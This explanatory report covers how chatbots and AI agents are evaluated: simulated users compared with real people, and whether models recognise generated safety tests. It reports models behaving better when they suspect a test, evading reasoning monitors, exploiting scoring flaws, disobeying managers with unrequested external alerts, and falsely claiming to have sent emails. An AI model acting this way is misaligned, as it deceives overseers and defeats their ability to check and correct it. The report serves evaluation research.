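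Comparing strong and weak models helps find such items. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps a question if a strong model solves it clearly more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solves it. The report explains that when the weak model does better, the answer key often contains a plausible but incorrect answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of each target model's ability to search for likely labelling errors in published tests. This method flagged 12% of the items in one set of hard coding comparisons but under 1% in a set of school mathematics problems.

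This method can't catch a question that every model gets wrong, so a person has to read those. At the passport office, a clerk could check each one against the current rules before anyone counts it as a failure. The office should also keep a random sample of the unfiltered questions, because a set chosen for difficulty can't show how often the chatbot fails on the rest.

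## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The tests described so far mostly consist of single questions, which a tester can write in advance. That doesn't work for a conversation, because what a user types next depends on the chatbot's reply. For example, "the fast one please" makes sense after a question about which service the user wants, but not after a question about when the passport expires. People can reply to the chatbot during the test, but this is slow and expensive, so testers usually have a language model act as a user simulator. Auditors play users in a similar way in safety tests.

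### Instructions for a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind for customer-service agents. The agent works for an online shop or an airline and can look up and change orders in a database, but it has to follow the company's rules. GPT-4 plays the customer and receives a written instruction for each of the 165 tasks.

One instruction tells the simulator to be Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these requests, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The simulator sees the conversation but not the agent's database searches, and it writes a special marker to end the conversation. A program then compares the database with the correct result. The shop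 accepts only one return or exchange per order, so the agent must return the bottle and change nothing else. Its messages must also include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

This scoring works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If an instruction left out how the customer wants to pay, the simulator might give a different answer each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. As a result, the simulated customers have unusually settled preferences, while someone who contacts a real shop may not have thought about which refund they would prefer until the agent asks.

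### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how much the simulator matters by replacing it with people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent used GPT-5.2 throughout.

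About 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Polite expressions such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. When the agent asked one person for a name and postcode, the person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, put each detail into a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

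Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for people, whom the researchers compared with other groups of people.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
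| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubts and objections | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

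For each feature in the first four parts, the score is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's values, divided by their sum, times 100. Short messages make up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, so the score is 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7. For task outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, average the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and subtract the result from 100. For ratings, they subtract from 100 the average difference between the model's and people's survey answers about the same conversations.

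The index is useful for finding large faults, but its behavioural scores compare averages across users, so a simulator that played the same average customer every time could still score well. The "reaction to errors" score counts words such as "instead" anywhere in a conversation, even when the agent has made no error. More capable models don't reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

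The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. A tester using the simulator with the highest rate would measure a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated customers who volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes a mistake.

"Success" here means that the conversation passed τ-bench's automatic check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. So although the simulators inflate the benchmark's score, we can't assume that the share of customers who got what they wanted differs by the same number of points.

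The researchers tried to make a simulator, GPT-5-mini, behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was only one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work, but a tester would need human conversations to find out.

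### Simulators against chat logs

The customers in that study had no orders of their own, whereas *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares simulated users with people who used chatbots for their own purposes. Its method, *realsim*, starts from 1,000 conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone sent at least four messages about one task, such as planning a trip or applying for a job. A language model summarised each task, and seven versions of simulated users then attempted the task with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

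The comparison covers eight dimensions: what users ask for, the feedback they give, their emotions, what they reveal about themselves, what they know, how much they write, their vocabulary and readability, and their language errors. The table shows three of these for the real users and four of the simulators. The last column is the total variation distance between simulated and real feedback, on a scale from 0 to 100.

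| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 |

Most simulators wrote far more than people, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer errors. GPT-5.2's error rate was close to people's, but the automatic grammar checker used to count errors doesn't show whether they were of the same kind. The general-purpose simulators also gave much more positive feedback than people did. This may be partly because they talked to a better chatbot, since the logs of real users include conversations with older and weaker models. The simulators sometimes made different requests, too. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a document, while GPT-4o-mini often asked how to improve one.

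These differences suggest that simulated users are easier for a chatbot to handle than real ones, but the study didn't measure how well the chatbot did with either group. The evidence from τ-bench on chatbot performance is more direct.

Giving the simulator a more detailed character didn't help much. The researchers had a model invent a suitable person for each task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. With these characters, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation, up from 659 without them. Its distance from real users on self-disclosure rose from 58.0 to 91.5. The simulator seems to volunteer details of its character's life that most people asking about blood sugar would leave out.

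UserLM was the closest match to real users on most measures. Unlike the others, it was trained on users' messages, some of which probably came from the conversations used in the test.

### A model trained to write users' messages

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, created UserLM because they suspected that a model trained to be a helpful assistant would simulate users poorly. They took 343,951 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. They then trained UserLM, a small language model, to use that summary and the conversation so far to predict each of the user's messages and when the user would stop replying.

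An AI-text detector gave UserLM's opening messages an average score of 80% for being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM also stayed in its role better than GPT-4o. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant responded by asking the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, and UserLM about 6%.

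Naous and colleagues then used both simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They conclude that more realistic users make the assistant struggle, but the lower score could also have other causes. UserLM revealed about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and far more often added its own demands, such as naming a function "rabbit". Some real users do both, but no people attempted these tasks, so nobody knows whether the assistant would have scored closer to 57.4% or 74.6% with real users.

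UserLM did poorly on τ-bench, where simulated users can be compared with people. Zhou and colleagues gave it an index of 62.0, well below those of the best general-purpose models. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators, including UserLM, than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions.

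The two studies may be compatible, since UserLM learned from short summaries of what chatbot users wanted, while τ-bench gives it a detailed script for a different setting. Together they show that a simulator can lower a score by playing the user badly. Suppose the passport office's simulated parent never mentions that a child will travel with one parent, even when the chatbot asks who is travelling. The chatbot then gives the wrong advice, and the test records a failure that the simulator caused.

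Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, measured how often simulators avoid both faults. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly and passed basic quality checks, and if at least one of three detectors classified the user as real.

| Simulated user | Requirements conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
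|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0, which the researchers trained for both aims, is clearly better than its predecessor, but only 13% of its conversations were valid when a task had seven requirements. Fooling one detector out of three is also a lenient standard. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for real users' conversations.

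The researchers also found that a language model is a poor judge of naturalness. Simulators trained to score well with such a judge passed as natural less often than one trained without a reward for naturalness. *ToolTurns* (2026) gives a possible reason. Its model judge scored simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 to 0.772), partly because the simulated users were more cooperative and wordy.

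### Profiles taken from real users

The most encouraging results come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used nine AI assistants, either for help with a mathematics problem or to write a document. The workers chose their own problems and topics, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the same conversations, had a language model rate the assistants, and checked whether its ratings agreed with the workers'.

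Some simulators received a profile of the person they were imitating, which a language model had extracted from that person's conversation. The profile could include what the person knew, which style of document they liked, and how they wrote and gave feedback. Profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. With profiles, the simulators' average message length in mathematics fell from 89.5 words to 23.5, much closer to the human average of 15.5.

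A correlation of 0.77 is close to the best this method could achieve, because the same judge's ratings of the human conversations correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.83. A simulated mathematics conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

Unlike the invented characters in realsim, these profiles describe how a particular person behaved. This is probably why they helped, but it also means that a profile may partly reflect how well that person's assistant did. For example, someone who got a confusing explanation may have asked for clarification repeatedly, and the profile would then describe a user who often seeks clarification. In document writing, part of the correlation may also come from distinguishing two weak models from the rest, which people rated similarly.

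Adding detail to a user profile didn't always help. For mathematics, the best profile described only how the person interacted, and simulators followed each trait less reliably as the researchers added others. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) used a more compact description, representing each user as an embedding, and tested it on a successor to τ-bench. A judge could nearly always recognise simulators that had no description of the user, and the embeddings made them harder to recognise.

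The passport office could build profiles from past conversations. It should check the resulting ratings on conversations it didn't use to build the profiles, and with chatbots of similar quality, since those are hard to choose between.

### Which users does a simulator represent?

A simulator that matches people on average may still match some groups much better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete shopping tasks from τ-bench with an agent that used GPT-4o. The study used 18 tasks, and each participant did four. Most groups had about 40 participants.

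The researchers scored each task by how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and chose three tasks at each possible score from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%. With speakers of Standard American English, it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, almost exactly the simulated average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded in 39.4%, more than 10 points below that average.

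The gap between the dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. In the United States, people succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks where the simulator never had. Some of this is expected from how they chose the tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs (0.8⁵), so a few tasks probably scored 0% by chance and would score higher if repeated. Task selection can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups had the same pool of tasks.

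The choice of simulator also affects the score. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent. Running several simulators would reveal the problem, but even if they produced similar scores, they could all overestimate success for the same group of people.

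### When the people are acting too

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing a role. They had to read a script, remember it and pursue wishes that weren't their own, which can make them worse at being customers than real customers are. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user in 62.2% of the former and 40.0% of the latter. Some of those people may have misread the script, a mistake real customers can't make, although they can express their wishes badly. The 63.6% success rate with people in Zhou and colleagues' study may therefore be lower than it would be with real customers.

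Role-players also lack a reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation and asked for the customer's next message. Another language model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

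The simulator closely matched the behavior of customers who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was considering the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Real customers in this group wrote that they were busy and then stopped replying, while the simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the overall error, but made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant.

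Chen argues that earlier studies couldn't find this because they all relied on people with assigned goals. Realsim is an exception because it uses chat logs, but those logs don't record whether users got what they wanted or gave up. Chen's evidence covers only sales on one service, where customers have more reason to leave than someone who needs a passport. Still, people also abandon forms and chatbots, whereas a τ-bench customer has instructions to get something done.

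Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For the passport office, the best testers would be applicants about to renew their passports. Employees could play applicants more cheaply, but they already know which documents to mention and won't close the chat and phone the office instead.

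## Can a model tell a generated safety test from real use?

Some situations that matter for safety are hard to rehearse with real people. Suppose a passport office plans to let an AI agent process applications by itself and wants to know whether the agent would hide a serious mistake from its supervisor. The office can't wait for this to happen with real passports, so it has to invent the supervisor, the mistake and the records. An agent that notices the scenario is invented may behave differently than it would in real use.

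### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the work of inventing a test. The tester writes a *seed instruction* describing in ordinary language what to test and what situation might bring it out. The auditor uses this to plan a scenario, write the target's system prompt and decide which software tools the target has. It then plays the user and makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Afterwards, a judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and how concerning the behaviour was overall.

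Setting up such a test takes a person minutes, and Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. But the auditor has to maintain an imaginary workplace, and any detail can look wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that an auditor with too little guidance created suspiciously convenient tools, wrote results that looked obviously fake, and didn't always act like a realistic user. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

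### What recognition does to a score

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test hides failures. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows this effect directly in a small experiment from November 2026. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable received a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, either with the plain prompt or with an added first line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

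Only one line differed, so that line caused the drop. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one scenario and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also told the model something it would normally have to guess. The 34% measured without the line may also be too low an estimate for real use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some of those runs.

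The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks with planted shortcuts, while the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in the scoring of a programming task. If that task is typical, much of the 20-point lead comes from avoiding recognisable traps and would disappear in ordinary work.

When models recognise that they are being tested, this can distort comparisons between them as well as their individual scores. In the first Petri trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better overall than GPT-5 on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic warned that precise comparisons were difficult because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

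### Better detectors and less readable evidence

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) is an early systematic study of this question. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the researchers' simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

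The study asked those models directly, so it shows what they could detect, not what they were thinking about during a test. Later and larger models do much better on the same kind of question. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked three Claude models to compare ordinary Petri audits with real transcripts. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, judged the audit more realistic in 66% of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. Each model judged audits of itself, so they didn't all read the same transcripts, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

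Models also say more often, without being asked, that they may be being tested. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, said this far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it generally puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

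The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about the same on most alignment tests. These findings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz infers that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course, but an increase in signs isn't enough to show that. Mowshowitz's worry about the unchanged scores is better founded, because a newer model can behave worse than an older one and still get the same score. Suppose two models each fail 6% of their tests, and neither ever fails a test it recognises. If the older model recognises 40% of tests, it fails 10% of the others. If the newer one recognises 60%, it fails 15% of the others.

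Testers may also lose the written reasoning that shows when a model suspects a test. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the scenario, and warns that such reasoning may not stay readable as training goes on. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A future drop in stated suspicion could therefore mean that tests have become more convincing, or only that models have stopped writing their suspicions down.

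### Cues from the task and cues from the surroundings

Souly and colleagues built their study around two things that could make a model suspect a test, the *environment* and the *task*. For a model acting as a passport agent, the environment could reveal the test if every applicant in the database were called John Smith. Even with flawless records, the task could reveal it if the agent found proof that its supervisor sells passports, which hardly ever happens to a real agent.

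The researchers began with real sessions in which the Institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor then recreated the task in a simulated environment. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers inspected the requests Claude Code sends and closely copied its tools and system prompt. They also ran scenarios in which the target model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had a chance to undermine safety research.

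| | Ordinary task | Opportunity for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Real surroundings | Staff sessions | No data |
| Simulated surroundings | Re-created sessions | Safety tests |

Comparing the two cells in the "ordinary task" column keeps the task constant, so only the surroundings can reveal the test. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. That figure may overstate how artificial the surroundings were, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from the model doing the judging. Opus 4.5 could therefore have used differences in writing style. But accuracy below 50% doesn't always mean that a model detects no difference, because one that was right only 20% of the time would be detecting a difference and misinterpreting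 it.

With the sabotage scenarios, every model tested in this way still picked out the tests, and their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes. Without being asked, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning first and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. A judge flagged some cases, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

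These percentages depend on how branches are counted. Petri's auditor may return to an earlier point after the target voices suspicion, which creates several branches of one conversation. If the target mentions a test in only the first two of three branches, awareness is 0% on the last branch, 67% on average, and 100% if one mention anywhere is enough. Souly and colleagues report these figures separately, and the percentages above are averages over branches. A rate based only on final branches would partly reflect how persistently the auditor retried.

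Suspicion caused by the task itself may be impossible to remove, but Souly and colleagues argue that it does less harm than it seems to, because the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. Suppose agents encounter a corrupt supervisor 99 times in tests for every time in real work, and the surroundings are identical. An agent that knew this would be 99% sure it was being tested in every case, including the real one, and would presumably behave the same way in all 100, so the tests would still predict what it does in real work. This fails if the real case contains some detail that the tests lack, because a model could then behave well in the tests and badly in the one case it knows to be real. It is therefore worth making the surroundings realistic even if the task itself makes the model suspect a test.

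### Filtering what the auditor does

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, applied this distinction partly by adding a *realism classifier*, a language model that checks each action the auditor is about to take and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. The target never sees the rejected version. The classifier has to flag a badly faked database but accept the corrupt supervisor, since the test would be pointless without one. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

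The developers also revised the seed instructions by hand. Vague seeds had left the auditor to fill in the gaps, often badly, so they added specific names, places and background. They deleted phrases implying that nobody was watching, made the opportunities for misbehaviour subtler, and had them appear later.

The researchers tested the two changes separately and together on ten target models, using two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a model that had mentioned a test in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10.5% with both changes. If the changes acted independently, together they would reduce evaluation awareness by about 51%, which is close to 47.3%. The changes therefore seem to remove mostly different faults, though medians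 across several models allow only a rough comparison.

Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's developers read the transcripts and found that this was likely because some targets didn't notice the opportunity now that it was surrounded by mundane material. For example, an agent that misbehaves in 20% of the tests in which it notices the opportunity would fail 20 of 100 tests if it noticed every time, but only 12 if it noticed in 60, even though its tendency to misbehave was the same.

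The lower count isn't necessarily wrong, because an agent would also overlook things in real work. But a tester who wants to know what the agent does when it notices an opportunity should calculate the rate only among tests where it noticed one. The tester could record this by checking, for instance, whether the agent opened the relevant document.

### Letting the target criticise the test

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model itself to improve the test, in a procedure called *critique refinement*. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result. A second copy of the target model reads the draft, along with everything the target has seen so far, and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target chooses the more realistic version. At every turn of the audit in the main experiment, four drafts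 went through two rounds of this process, and a knockout tournament then selected one.

The researchers ran 149 seed instructions on four targets. They measured realism with the win rate against real transcripts.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
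| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Explicit suspicion also became less common in GPT-5.5's outputs, though there was very little to begin with. Opus 4.8 still chose the real transcript in 93% of pairs. The measured gains may also be slightly inflated, because the same model criticised and selected the drafts and then judged the result, so part of the improvement could be specific to that judge. The arrangement also gives the target model some influence over its own test. It could deliberately leave clues for the copy being tested, although the researchers saw no sign of reasoning to that end.

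Repeatedly critiquing and revising a single draft helped much more than generating more drafts. Sixteen rounds raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, whereas picking the best of several unrevised drafts barely changed it. The auditor can remove a specific fault once a critique identifies it, but is likely to repeat that fault if it only writes another draft.

The 16 rounds also made the audits drift from the seed's purpose. The score for keeping to it fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell most steeply with GPT-5.5, so the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Only replacing the critic restored the score. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the test's specific purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give advice on high-stakes scenarios, which helped preserve the purpose but made the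 audits less realistic. The drift doesn't explain the rise in win rates, though, because they also rose on seeds where the audits had kept to their purpose.

The researchers also tried using the same amount of compute for longer audits, giving the auditor 235 turns rather than 30 and letting it go back and try different approaches. On average, the worst behaviour it found was more concerning than anything from the refined audit of the same seed, but the conversations were far less realistic. Even the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of only 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparison. Longer audits are therefore better for finding out whether a model can misbehave at all, but they are a poor guide to what it does when nobody is pressing it.

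### Why GPT-5.5 looked better and the others worse

The transcripts suggest that concerning behaviour changed because critique refinement altered the audits in several ways, and the targets differed in which of these changes affected them. For all the targets that the researchers examined closely, harmful purposes became less obvious, problems built up more slowly, pressure on the target fell, and conversations grew longer. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8. The rise in concerning behaviour could also mean that targets had been behaving well because they recognised the test, but GPT-5.5's fall doesn't fit that explanation.

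In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 failed largely by taking drastic action that nobody had requested. In one scenario, it was monitoring a power station and found evidence of false emissions reports. Managers ordered it to stand down when a false submission was about to go out, and it disobeyed them by sending an alert outside the company. In the refined version, no emission limit had been exceeded, nobody ordered it to stand down, and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the decision to management. Across all the seeds, the number of transcripts with marked initiative of this kind fell from 13 in the ordinary audits to 5 in the refined ones. GPT-5.5 had also complied with blunt harmful requests more readily than the other two targets, and the refined audits removed most of those requests.

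Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a user announced a harmful purpose, but it was more likely to comply when the same purpose emerged gradually during routine work with someone who seemed entitled to ask. Transcripts with a marked failure of this kind rose from 4 to 19, and in many of them the model had already noted the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work during long tasks, for example by saying it had sent an email when it had no means of sending one. Its transcripts with a marked failure of this kind rose from 5 to 14, as the short ordinary audits had given it little chance to misreport its work.

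The refined audits are partly different tests from the originals. In one part of their analysis, the researchers take the change in scores as a sign that evaluation awareness had been affecting the audits. Their reading of the transcripts supports a weaker conclusion, that realistic situations bring out different faults from melodramatic ones. To isolate the effect of recognizing a test, a tester has to keep the scenario the same and change only what the target believes, as in peralice's one-line experiment.

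### Running the target in real software

For coding agents, the second technique from Ahlqvist and colleagues, called *DISH*, makes the target's surroundings realistic more directly. It runs the target inside a real coding *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and commands. They used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and the equivalent products for OpenAI's and Google's. The target then receives the harness's real system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders. The auditor still plays the user and makes up the results of the target's commands.

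On 24 coding scenarios, the harness alone raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The other three targets gained one or two percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Adding critique refinement produced the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The harness alone didn't reduce stated suspicion, which is less surprising given that most of the scenarios involved temptations that are unusual even with a genuine system prompt, such as a chance to sabotage a competitor.

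To keep differences in task from affecting the comparison, the researchers used the Institute's method. They started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the session it came from. With either technique alone, the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, so these models still identified the real session more than four times out of five. Combining the techniques did not consistently improve the win rate in this comparison.

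This result is much worse than the best accuracy of 62% in the Institute's study, even though the harness was now genuine rather than a copy. The studies used different sessions, auditors and questions, so the gap isn't an exact measure of progress in detection. But it fits Souly and colleagues' warning that more capable models would recognise their simulations more easily. The remaining clues probably come from the parts the auditor still invents, which is why other researchers give auditors real files or begin from real sessions.

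### Mistaking reality for a test

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention *Gram*, a similar tool for auditing Gemini agents. Using it, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that measured sabotage fell close to zero with more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave. It's hard to say which change mattered more, but the agents evidently looked worse in the artificial tests than in the realistic ones, perhaps because they took the artificial scenarios for fiction.

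The same belief is dangerous when it is false. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulated network and ask it to break into a computer there, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet. The model might find evidence that the computer it is attacking belongs to a real company, discount that evidence and carry on with the task.

Such a model could reasonably treat the situation as a simulation at first, because the testers had said it was one. Its error would be to continue doing so as the contrary evidence grew. A passport agent that had learned to treat every alarming situation as a test could make the same error and approve a fraudulent application, on the assumption that no passport would be printed. The office could check for this on a system with no outside connections by telling the agent that the applicants are fictional, adding more and more signs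 that they are real, and seeing whether the agent stops to ask.

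## How far can real prompts and sessions repair a generator?

An auditor has less to invent if the tester supplies some real material. The tester can train a generator on chat logs, give the auditor real software and files, start a test partway through a real session, or replay real conversations and change only the model that answers. The tester can also build templates from logs, but these keep only the wording of a request.

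### Learning to write like users

In 2026, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme tried to improve the messages that auditors write. They paired prompts from WildChat with short descriptions and used the pairs to teach *base models* to turn a description into a prompt. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B many examples in its instructions, and trained Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000.

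A judge found the resulting prompts much harder to distinguish from real ones than prompts from Claude Haiku 4.5, an assistant model, even when Haiku also saw many examples. Haiku's assistant training may explain the gap, though the models differ in other ways. UserLM, the user simulator described earlier, also started from a base model. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM may write more toxic text because it probably skipped the usual safety training. Real users write toxic messages too, but testers should choose how many to include rather than accept whatever share the generator produces.

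The generators did worse on coding requests than on the kind of prompt found in WildChat. A passport office could expect a similar drop, since people don't write to a government office the way they write to a free chatbot.

The researchers then let Petri's auditor call the Llama 405B generator during tests for sycophancy. They compared the tests with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The realism win rate of the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but whole audits became no more realistic.

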